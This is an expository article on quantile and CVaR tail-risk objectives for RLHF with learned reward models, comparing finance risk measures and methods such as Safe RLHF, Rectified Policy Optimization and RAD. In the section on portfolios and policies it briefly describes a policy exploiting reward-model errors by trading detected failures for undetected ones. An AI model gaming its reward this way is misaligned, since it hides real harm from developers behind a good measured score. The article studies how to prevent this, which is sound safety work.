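# Quantile and tail-risk objectives for preventing rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement learning on learned reward models

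## Reward models, rare failures and measures of the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers collect comparisons between outputs, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Training usually maximizes the average score. A tail-risk objective instead tries to raise the scores of the worst outputs, the lower tail of the distribution, so that training also acts on failures too rare to noticeably change the average. The main measures used in these objectives, quantiles and conditional value at risk (CVaR), come from finance, where banks and investors use them to limit large losses.

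### How training on a reward model works

Researchers call the system being trained a policy. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every available action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole written answer, or completion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats a prompt and its completion as a complete rollout, which the reward model scores as a whole. For a robot, a rollout is an episode of many movements.

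Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. This model writes two or more completions for each prompt, and annotators, who may be people or another AI model, mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model $r$ to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen completion and $y_r$ the rejected one, the probability of that choice is

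$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log P$ over all recorded comparisons. A completion that scores two points higher than the other should be preferred about 88% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of utility.

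The formula also gives little weight to how far a bad completion scores below a good one once the order is clear, and this property matters more for rare failures. When the bad completion is five points below, the loss on that pair is only about 0.007, so pushing it down to ten points below would barely reduce the loss. A rude answer and a catastrophic one can therefore end up with similar scores unless annotators also compared bad answers with each other, and they may never have seen very rare failures to compare. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of modern RLHF, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. A failure that occurs once in a million outputs would most likely be absent from such a dataset.

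In the last step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Without some restraint this can end in degenerate text: Lambert mentions repetition, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and arrives at an extremely wrong answer. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, usually the one from which this step began, the objective is

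$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Both averages run over prompts and over completions drawn from the current policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Moving the penalty inside the first average gives each rollout its own regularised reward,

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

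If $\beta = 0.2$ and the policy is 20 times more likely than the reference model to write an answer, that answer loses about 0.6 points.

The KL penalty is itself an average, which limits how well it can prevent rare failures. Suppose the reference model gives a disastrous answer once in a million attempts and the trained policy gives it once in ten thousand. This hundredfold rise adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence, which at $\beta = 0.2$ lowers the penalized reward by less than 0.0001.

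RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. Learned scores remain important for qualities that a program cannot check this way, such as tone and much of what people mean by harm.

### How good rollouts offset a rare disaster

Suppose a reward model's scores run from about −7 to 7, as in one experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025). Policy A scores 3.00 on every rollout. Policy B scores 3.02 on 999 rollouts out of 1,000 and −7, a disaster, on the remaining one. A averages 3.00 and B averages about 3.01, so an optimiser of the average will choose B, which will produce about a thousand disasters in a million answers. More generally, a failure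 that has probability $p$ and lowers the score by $D$ points lowers the average by $pD$. When $p$ is small, an improvement of about $pD$ in every other answer offsets it.

Zhao and colleagues note that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. They also tested how much failure rates can differ between models with similar average reward. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), using a toxicity classifier as the source of reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a term from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. All the training methods reached nearly the same average reward. The standard methods reduced the probability of a listed term quickly at first and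 then not much further, while a method that deliberately sampled low-scoring outputs reduced it far more. The experiment was very small, but its strength is that it measured failures with a word list rather than the reward model's own scores.

Limiting average harm has the same defect. Some developers train a separate model to score harmfulness and require its mean score to stay within a limit. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that good outputs can then offset toxic ones, and they optimise CVaR instead.

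### The reward distribution, the α-quantile and CVaR

In each rollout, the policy answers a sampled prompt and receives a reward $R$. Over many rollouts, these rewards form a distribution, where $F(z) = P(R \le z)$ is the share of rollouts that score $z$ or less. $R$ can be the bare score $r$ or the regularised reward $G$, and the choice affects which rollouts count as bad. A rollout can have a low $G$ because the reward model scored it badly or because the policy now produces it far more often than the reference model would.

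The risk level α is the fraction of worst outcomes that counts as the tail. The α-quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the reward below which roughly that fraction of rollouts falls:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average reward of the worst α fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big].$$

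This expression is exact when rewards vary continuously. For lists of separate values, and for most optimisation, a different formula is more useful. It goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it for rewards as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\big]\right\},$$

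where $(t)_+$ equals $t$ if $t$ is positive and zero otherwise. Pick a candidate threshold η, find how far rewards fall short of it on average (counting zero for those above it), divide by α, and subtract the result from η. The α-quantile is a threshold that makes this quantity as large as possible, and the maximum is the CVaR. Nobody has to sort the rewards or know the quantile in advance.

Here are twenty rewards, from worst to best:

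−8, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6

| Risk level α | Rollouts in the tail | α-quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| 10% | 2 | −1 | −4.5 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 25% | 5 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 20 | 6 | 2.4 |

At α = 10% the tail holds the two worst rollouts, and their average is (−8 − 1)/2 = −4.5. At 12.5% it holds two and a half, so the third-worst reward, 0, gets half weight: (−8 − 1 + ½·0)/2.5 = −3.6. The threshold formula gives the same answer at η = 0, where the average shortfall is 9/20 and 0 − 8 × 9/20 = −3.6. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) stress that the boundary outcome is split this way, because CVaR for a list of outcomes is not generally the plain average of everything beyond the quantile, although many people think it is.

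At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, which standard RLHF maximizes. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome. The quantile is a weaker objective because it ignores how bad the rewards below it are. If the worst rollout scored −80 instead of −8, the 10% quantile would still be −1, but the CVaR would drop to −40.5.

### Signs and levels in finance

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, and Liu and colleagues use the convention natural to reinforcement learning: α is the worst fraction, and higher is better. Writers on finance usually reverse both. They measure losses, so lower is better, and they state a confidence level, which is the share of outcomes outside the tail. For a loss $L = -R$ and a confidence level $c = 1 - \alpha$,

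$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = -\,\mathrm{CVaR}_c(L).$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% thus correspond to α = 10%, 5% and 1%. The Bank for International Settlements' international standards for bank capital require banks to compute expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence, or α = 2.5% (BIS, 2026). The BIS glossary describes expected shortfall as the average of the potential losses beyond the VaR, which is the same quantity as above with the sign changed.

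Quantiles translate in the same way when outcomes vary continuously, but on a short list the two definitions can pick adjacent outcomes. For the twenty outcomes at 90% confidence, the VaR is 0 under the loss definition and −1 under the reward definition. The CVaR is a loss of 4.5 under both. Notation also varies, as Rockafellar and Uryasev use α for the VaR itself, while Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the confidence level.

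### Portfolios and policies

In Rockafellar and Uryasev's application an investor divides money among several assets. Each scenario assigns a return to every asset, the portfolio's return is the weighted sum, and the investor looks for the weights with the lowest CVaR of loss. The counterparts in reward-model training are these:

| Investing | Reward-model training |
|---|---|
| Portfolio: a share of money for each asset | Policy: a probability for each completion |
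| Asset returns, which set the portfolio's result in a scenario | Rewards of rollouts |
| Historical sample, standing in for future returns | Reward model, standing in for the judgement it imitates |

The analogy is loose in two places, the first of which is diversification. A portfolio holds all its assets at once, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another in the same scenario. A policy that mixes good and bad answers gives each user only one of them, so a user who gets a bad answer doesn't benefit from the good ones.

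The other difference, which matters more, concerns data. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that the distribution of returns does not depend on the portfolio. Tamar and colleagues observe that this suits investing, since an investment strategy generally does not affect asset prices, but fails in reinforcement learning, where the parameters being adjusted also affect which outcomes occur. A developer therefore has to draw new rollouts as the policy changes. This adds work, but it also means the developer can generate more data. At α = 1%, an investor with 500 days of returns has only five days in the tail and cannot get more past data, while a developer who draws 100,000 rollouts has a thousand in the tail. Drawing more rollouts reduces sampling error, the error that comes from seeing only a finite number of outcomes.

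The reward model, however, usually stays the same from one batch to the next. Its error is the gap between its score and the true reward, which is the score a rollout would get from the judgement the model imitates. Extra rollouts don't reduce that gap. The fixed reward model is therefore most similar to the investor's historical sample, while the investor has no real equivalent of a fresh batch of rollouts. An optimiser can exploit the same errors throughout training, and investors lose money in the same way when they rely on tails estimated from too little data.

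Suppose the twenty rewards are true rewards, and the reward model gives the worst rollout a 3 instead of a −8. This error is a missed failure, a bad rollout with a good score. The opposite error, a good rollout with a bad score, is a false alarm. The missed failure raises the mean from 2.4 to 2.95 and the 10% CVaR from a true −4.5 to a perceived −0.5, a shift about seven times as large. A policy that replaced the failures its reward model detects with failures the model misses would have an excellent perceived CVaR while doing just as much harm. Exploitation means raising the measured objective through its errors, without improving behaviour.

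Published results do not always rule out the possibility that a tail objective improves the measured tail without reducing real failures. In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues could no longer calculate failure probabilities from a word list, so they counted an output as bad when the reward model used in training scored it below a cutoff, −5 in one setting and −7 in the other. They chose the cutoffs after reading outputs by hand, and accepted missing some undesirable outputs to avoid flagging text that was merely nonsensical or irrelevant. Their method lowered the rate of outputs below the cutoff at a given average return. This improves the measured tail, but the value of any tail objective depends on whether real failures also become rarer.

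## Choosing which outcomes to penalise and how

A developer has to decide which rollouts to compare to find the tail, which number summarises the tail, and whether training should maximise that number or only keep it above a limit. A poor decision on any of these can leave a rare failure unpenalised even when the reward model scores it correctly.

### Pooled, per-prompt and nested tails

The simplest tail pools all rollouts. Draw prompts from the training distribution $D$, draw the policy's answers, and take the worst α fraction of all the rewards together:

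$$J_{\text{pooled}}(\pi) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(X,Y)\big), \qquad X \sim D,\; Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X).$$

A per-prompt tail holds the prompt fixed, finds the worst α fraction of the policy's answers to that prompt, and averages the result over prompts:

$$J_{\text{prompt}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\Big], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Liu and colleagues optimise the per-prompt version. They attribute this version to RA-RLHF, the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues, although RA-RLHF in practice ranks a batch pooled across prompts. A tail can also be defined over prompts alone. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms, gives each prompt one cumulative risk value and compares models by the average of these values over the worst 5% of prompts.

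Pooled CVaR can miss a rare failure that per-prompt CVaR penalises. Suppose nine prompts in ten are easy, such as requests for recipes. The policy's answers to them score 8, except for one in a hundred that contains a dangerous mistake and scores 1. The remaining prompts are hard, such as questions about a legal dispute. Half of the answers to those score 0 and half score −2, and all of them are acceptable. At α = 5% the pooled tail consists entirely of the −2 answers, which make up exactly 5% of all rollouts. The dangerous recipes score higher than that, so replacing them all with answers that score 8 would leave the pooled CVaR at −2. The same change would raise the ordinary mean by 0.063 and the per-prompt objective by 1.26, because the CVaR on easy prompts would go from 6.6 to 8.

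Even a reward model that fits its training comparisons well can score acceptable answers to hard prompts below dangerous answers to easy ones. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, a reward model that adds 5 points to every recipe and subtracts 5 from every legal answer fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that doesn't. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a recipe that scores 1 is better or worse than a legal answer that scores −2, but a tail computed over scores pooled across prompts treats the legal answer as worse.

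One remedy is to anchor the scores. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a cost model, which is a reward model for harm in which high scores are bad. It learns from comparisons between answers and from a label marking each answer safe or unsafe. The training formula treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt, so costs pooled across prompts can be ranked meaningfully to find the tail.

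Per-prompt tails miss a different kind of failure, one concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose every answer scores 5, except on one prompt in 10,000, where every answer scores −95. That prompt might contain a phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour. Because the per-prompt objective averages over prompts, the failure lowers it by only 0.01, whereas it lowers the pooled 1% CVaR by 1 point. Pooled tails therefore suit failures concentrated on a few prompts, and per-prompt tails suit occasional failures on ordinary prompts. The pooled value can never exceed the per-prompt value, since pooling takes the worst rollouts across all prompts, so CVaR figures from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

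Per-prompt tails also require more samples to estimate. At α = 1%, the policy has to answer a prompt 100 times to produce one tail rollout on average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) draw only two answers per prompt and compute quantiles over the samples from all their processors, so their tail is pooled across prompts. Liu and colleagues keep the per-prompt tail but train a second network to predict its threshold from the prompt and the risk level. Data from one prompt can then help estimate the threshold for similar prompts.

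Both versions are static: they look at the reward of the finished rollout. When a rollout has many steps, a nested (or iterated) objective instead applies the tail at every step. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, define it by working backwards from the last step $H$:

$$V_h(s) = r_h(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big), \qquad a = \pi_h(s), \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

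Here $s$ is the current state, $r_h$ the reward at step $h$, and $s'$ the random next state. The value at each step counts only the worst α fraction of what could happen next, and the value of each next state is calculated in the same way from the step after it.

A game with two successive fair coin tosses shows how nested CVaR differs from static CVaR. The game pays 0 if both tosses land tails and 10 otherwise, and α is 50%. A zero has probability one quarter, so the worst half of outcomes is half zeros and half tens, and the static CVaR is 5. The nested CVaR is 0, because the worst half of the first toss is tails, and the worst half of the second toss is then tails again. If a single draw decided the game with the same odds, the nested CVaR would also be 5. Nested CVaR therefore depends on when the randomness is resolved as well as on the distribution of rewards. In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar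 Escamill and colleagues (2024) count this lack of "law invariance" as a drawback of nested measures, along with the difficulty of interpreting them.

Repeated pessimism also slows learning. Chen and colleagues measure this by regret, the total value an algorithm loses while learning. They construct a hard case in which any algorithm's regret contains the factor $\alpha^{-(H-1)/2}$, which is about 700,000 for α = 5% and only ten steps. The bound describes a worst case, but it makes a general guarantee for long rollouts unlikely.

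Preference feedback also complicates the choice, because annotators compare whole rollouts. Many sequences of step rewards add up to the same total, but a nested CVaR computed from step rewards would generally differ between them. *RA-PbRL* therefore requires a risk measure to depend only on the reward of the whole rollout, and shows that both a static and a nested version can meet this condition. In the nested version, only the final score enters the recursion, and each earlier step takes the CVaR of the values that follow it. The paper's regret bound for the nested version grows as the rarest reachable state, or the rarest feature of a rollout, becomes less likely. The bound for the static version doesn't include these probabilities and depends on the risk level mainly through 1/α.

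The experiments in that paper were small. One used a made-up environment with four states, three actions and six steps, at risk levels from 5% to 40%. Another used a simulated running robot with 10,000 preference labels. The new algorithm accumulated less regret than the earlier ones, and results varied more between runs as α shrank.

With a static tail objective, the best policy may need to depend on the rollout's history, because whether a late risk is worth taking depends on how well the rollout has gone so far. A rollout already far above the threshold can lose some reward and still stay above it. This dependence is awkward for a robot controller that observes only the present state, but it matters less for a language model, which conditions on everything it has written so far.

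Language models also lack the random next state that Chen and colleagues' formula requires, because appending a given word to a text has only one possible result. A nested measure therefore has to treat the model's random choice of words as the source of risk. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies nested measures to language models in a method that learns directly from comparisons. A static tail is the more natural choice when a reward model scores only the finished answer, while a nested tail is easier to justify for agents that must remain safe from whatever situation they have already reached.

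### Quantiles against CVaR

The measure determines which of two policies training favours. Policy A scores 10 with probability 94% and 0 with probability 6%. Policy C scores 12 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%. The worst 5% of C's rollouts consists of the 1% that score −100 and another 4% that score 12, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × 12)/0.05 = −10.4.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy C | Preferred |
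|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4 | 10.88 | C |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 12 | C |
| 5% CVaR | 0 | −10.4 | A |

The quantile favours C even more strongly than the mean does, because C's disasters are rarer than α and so don't affect it. A 1% quantile would reflect them, but not if C failed slightly less often.

In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) lists conditions for a sensible measure of risk. Translated into rewards, a coherent measure never falls when every outcome improves, rises by $k$ when every outcome rises by $k$, and doubles when every outcome doubles. The value of two combined positions must also be at least the sum of their separate values, so that combining them doesn't create risk. Financial writers, who work with losses, call this last condition subadditivity.

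The quantile of a total score can be worse than the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Suppose two graders score each piece of code that a policy writes, one for correctness and one for security. Each deducts 100 points with probability 4%, independently of the other. Each grader's 5% quantile is 0, so neither quantile reflects the deductions. But at least one grader deducts points on 7.84% of rollouts, so the 5% quantile of the total is −100. CVaR avoids this problem in this example. It is −80 for each grader and −103.2 for the total, which is better than the two graders' sum of −160.

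When training a policy, this condition matters mainly if several scores attach to the same rollout, as in the coding example, because different users' answers cannot offset one another. However, the quantile does not reflect how severe the outcomes beyond it are, and this problem applies to policies in any set-up.

A quantile limit ignores how bad outcomes are beyond the quantile, and an optimiser can exploit this. Basak and Shapiro proved this in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) for an investor who trades continuously and must keep wealth above a floor with a given probability. The limit allows the investor to leave some states of the market unprotected, and the worst states cost the most to protect against. The best plan therefore covers the moderately bad states and abandons the worst ones, where the investor loses more than they would without the limit. Better data would not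 help, because the investor in this model already knows the true distribution of returns. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead. A policy under a limit on its 5% quantile can similarly fix the failures that require giving up little reward and let the 5% that require giving up the most become arbitrarily bad.

Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) recount in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* that international regulators adopted VaR as their official risk measure in 1996. Critics soon objected that VaR could penalise diversification and did not measure losses beyond the quantile. Regulators later turned to expected shortfall, and the confidence level moved from 99% to 97.5%. When losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, with the 99% VaR 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall 2.34.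 When losses follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of markets with frequent large moves, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than VaR. The new rule therefore requires more capital mainly where extreme losses are more likely.

Quantiles still have advantages, and one of them, insensitivity to extreme values, matters more for reward models than for banks. The comparisons used to train a reward model barely constrain the gap between its scores for a bad answer and a very bad one, so an extreme score may reflect the network more than the answer's quality. A CVaR objective would change with the size of that score, while a quantile depends only on how many rollouts fall above and below it. This insensitivity is a drawback when the extreme score is accurate.

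Quantiles are also easier than CVaR to check against new data, a process called backtesting in finance. If an estimated 1% quantile is right, about 100 of 10,000 fresh rollouts should fall below it, with a standard deviation of about ten. A count of 180 would show that the estimate is wrong, however bad those rollouts were. Checking a CVaR requires averaging the tail rewards, and one or two extreme values can dominate that average. The Basel rules reflect this difficulty, since they set capital by expected shortfall but still base the backtesting of banks' models on counts of VaR breaches.

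### Mixtures and exponential weighting

CVaR is blind too, but to everything above the tail. A policy that scores 0.1 on every rollout has a 5% CVaR of 0.1, which beats policy A's 0 even though A scores 10 on 94% of its rollouts. Developers who don't want to give up that much can mix the mean and CVaR:

$$J_c(\pi) = (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}[R] + c\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R).$$

With $c = 0.5$, A scores 4.7, C scores 0.24 and the uniformly mediocre policy scores 0.1. A overtakes C once $c$ exceeds about 0.125, so even a small share of CVaR reverses the original ranking.

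The exponential measure, also called entropic risk, avoids the sharp boundary between tail and non-tail:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(R) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R}\big].$$

As λ approaches zero this becomes the mean, and as λ grows it approaches the worst outcome. It weights every rollout in proportion to $e^{-\lambda R}$, so the weight rises smoothly as the reward falls. It switches from C to A at λ ≈ 0.014.

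The smooth objective can put nearly all its weight on a few rollouts. At λ = 0.1, A's value is 9.0 and C's is −54, and C's disasters, which are 1% of its rollouts, receive 99.9% of the weight. CVaR can multiply a rollout's natural weight by at most 1/α, or 20 at α = 5%, so the same disasters receive 20% of the weight. This cap limits how far a single wildly wrong score can steer training. The parameter λ also has to suit the scale of the scores, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying λ by ten. The risk level α is a proportion, so it does not depend on the scale. For a learned reward whose extreme scores are unreliable, a mixture of mean and CVaR is easier to control than the smooth objective.

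### Limits on average harm and on individual answers

Any of these measures can serve as a goal that training keeps improving, or as a limit within which training maximises average reward. If the limit requires a 5% CVaR of at least −5, policy A qualifies and C doesn't. A limit of −15 would admit C, so it would not push training to reduce C's disasters.

The usual way to train a policy under a limit is to add the constrained quantity to the objective, weighted by a multiplier that rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while it is within the limit. Under a CVaR limit, the policy is therefore always optimising a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, with the weighting adjusted during training. The developer specifies an acceptable CVaR instead of its weight, which is easier if the scores have a meaningful zero.

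Most work on language models, including Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), limits average cost. This lets safe answers offset harmful ones, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". In their example, a policy answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The mean is −2.5, so the policy satisfies the limit even though half of its answers are unsafe. They also trained a real model whose average cost started below the threshold while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and the average-cost limit did not make it safer.

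Rectified Policy Optimization penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$, the average amount by which individual answers exceed the safety boundary. Safe answers contribute zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. This penalty is the shortfall term from Rockafellar and Uryasev's CVaR formula with the threshold fixed at the safety boundary, so the method needs no risk level. The tail consists of all answers that the cost model scores as unsafe, and it shrinks as the policy improves.

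Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. On Alpaca-7B, 96.1% of the method's answers were safe according to their cost model, compared with 90.6% for Safe RLHF, 80.7% for SACPO and 44.0% before training. On the smaller Llama3.2-3B, the figures were 91.5%, 76.7%, 53.7% and 41.6%, in the same order.

GPT-4 also judged the answers, because the same cost model had supplied the training signal. It rated 72.0% of the new method's Alpaca answers safe, against 51.2% for Safe RLHF and 59.5% for SACPO. The two evaluations used partly different prompts, which may explain some of the drop from 96% under the cost model to 72% under GPT-4. The new method ranked above both others under both judges, which is better evidence than the cost model's scores alone.

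In theory, the method aims for no unsafe answer to any prompt. Training cannot fully achieve this, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. Peng and colleagues accept that finding such a policy may be impossible, and they cap the penalty's multiplier so that it cannot grow indefinitely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects per-answer limits, arguing that they would make training focus on the single largest violation and become brittle. It instead penalises $\max(\mathbb{E}[C],0)$, which averages $C$ before cutting off at zero.

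In the two-prompt example, the penalty is 0 if averaging comes before the cut-off and 2.5 if it comes after. The objection is fair against a strict rule that no answer may ever exceed the boundary, but Peng and colleagues' penalty averages the excesses, so the largest one alone doesn't determine it. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) seek a different compromise by building a risk-aware measure into constrained fine-tuning.

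### Limits on quantiles and whole distributions

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Quantile-Guided Alignment, a framework in which users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of the reward distribution, for one reward or for several at once. The framework enforces these targets by adding a term to the usual reward in otherwise standard RLHF.

A short derivation shows why an added reward can enforce a quantile. To require that the α-quantile be at least $b$ is, apart from ties, to require that no more than an α fraction of rollouts score below $b$. That fraction is itself an average, of a quantity that equals 1 when $R < b$ and 0 otherwise. A multiplier μ therefore turns the limit into a fixed deduction from each offending rollout:

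$$R' = R - \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}\{R < b\}.$$

Any algorithm that maximises average reward can then optimise $R'$. The deduction is the same for a rollout just below $b$ and for a catastrophe, so the objective still ignores how far a rollout falls below $b$. Setting targets at several quantiles reduces this problem. Policy C meets a target of 0 at the 5% quantile, but its 0.5% quantile is −100, so a second target above −100 at that quantile would rule it out.

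Wang and colleagues tested the framework on conversation and code generation, and report that it significantly improved quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. This supports the claim that developers can move a chosen part of the distribution. However, a quantile does not measure whether catastrophes beyond the lowest target become less severe.

Chittepu and colleagues constrain the whole distribution of costs. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, an old way to compare distributions: one policy is safer than another if its cost is no higher at any quantile. Two policies often fail to meet this standard in either direction, since one may be better in most cases and worse in a few. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), therefore measures how far the trained policy improves on a reference policy. With $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$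 for the $q$-quantiles of the two policies' costs, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Computing this means sorting the costs of both policies, pairing them by rank, and adding up the gaps wherever the trained policy has the lower cost. The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each rank counts. Equal weights correspond to the mean, a narrow spike to VaR, and weights on the worst ranks alone to CVaR. Weights that never decrease towards higher costs give the spectral risk measures, a coherent family that includes the mean, CVaR and all mixtures of the two. Because the sorted order changes abruptly, RAD replaces the strict pairing with a slightly blurred one from optimal transport, which gives smooth gradients.

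The constraint counts the ranks at which the policy has improved but ignores those at which it has become worse. Suppose the reference policy always has cost 0, and the trained policy has cost −20 on 99% of rollouts and 200 on the remaining 1%. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the left side of the constraint is 18, well above the minimum of 10 that the experiments required. Yet the trained policy's average cost over its worst 10% is 2, higher than the reference policy's 0. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees a reduction of κ only if no rank gets worse. They report that in their runs the deteriorations typically shrank almost to zero as training converged, but a few sampled quantiles could miss a rare catastrophe at the very last ranks.

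They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, trained reward and cost models on the BeaverTails dataset of human preferences, and compared seven sets of weights with Safe RLHF. They set Safe RLHF's cost limit at −10, which matches κ = 10 because the reference model's average cost was about 0. In the first test, the cost model judged which answers were safe. The second test used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures are averages over three training runs.

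| Training method | Safe answers, by the cost model | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 12% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% / 29% |
| RAD, Wang distortion | 96% | 25% / 26% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% / 21% |
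| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% / 20% |

The last four rows use weights that rise gradually towards the worst ranks. The exponential version gives the worst rank about 20 times the weight of the best. Unlike the entropic measure, it assigns weights by rank, not by the size of the cost.

CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe answers. Compared with Safe RLHF, they lowered the tail cost but raised the average cost, which is the trade a tail objective should make. VaR weights did worst. Their results varied by ten percentage points between runs, and they did not clearly improve even the quantile they targeted. All three versions (CVaR, VaR and linear) produced less helpful answers than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model's scores.

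The advantage is much less clear with an independent judge. The CVaR version's lead of about four points on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs. The power and exponential versions lead by eight to ten points, with almost half of the comparisons tied. The two methods also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a comparison with RAD's own equal-weights version better isolates the effect of weighting the tail. In that comparison, CVaR leads 97% to 92% on the cost model, but the equal-weights figure varied by five points between runs.

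Neither test measures severity. The first column treats answers with costs of 1 and 100 as equally unsafe, and the second records only which of two answers is less harmful. The results favour CVaR or gradually rising weights over a single quantile, but they don't show how these constraints affect failures much rarer than the worst 10%.

### Setting the risk level

A developer can choose α based on the failure rate that matters. If a failure has probability $p$ smaller than α, it makes up a fraction $p/\alpha$ of the tail. If it scores $D$ points below the rest of the tail, removing it raises the CVaR by $pD/\alpha$. The table applies this to a failure that happens once in 10,000 rollouts and scores 112 points below everything else, the same gap as in policy C.

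| Risk level α | Share of the tail that is this failure | Rise in CVaR if it disappears | Rollouts needed for 100 in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.22 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.12 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 11.2 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 112 | 1,000,000 |

At α = 1%, the failure makes up only 1% of the tail, and mediocre answers make up the rest. Improving each of those answers by 1.13 points would raise the CVaR as much as eliminating the failure, so mediocre answers can still offset the failure even though good ones no longer can. This calculation also assumes a generous gap of 112 points between the failure and the mediocre answers. If the reward model places the failure only 5 points below them, eliminating it would raise the CVaR by only 0.05.

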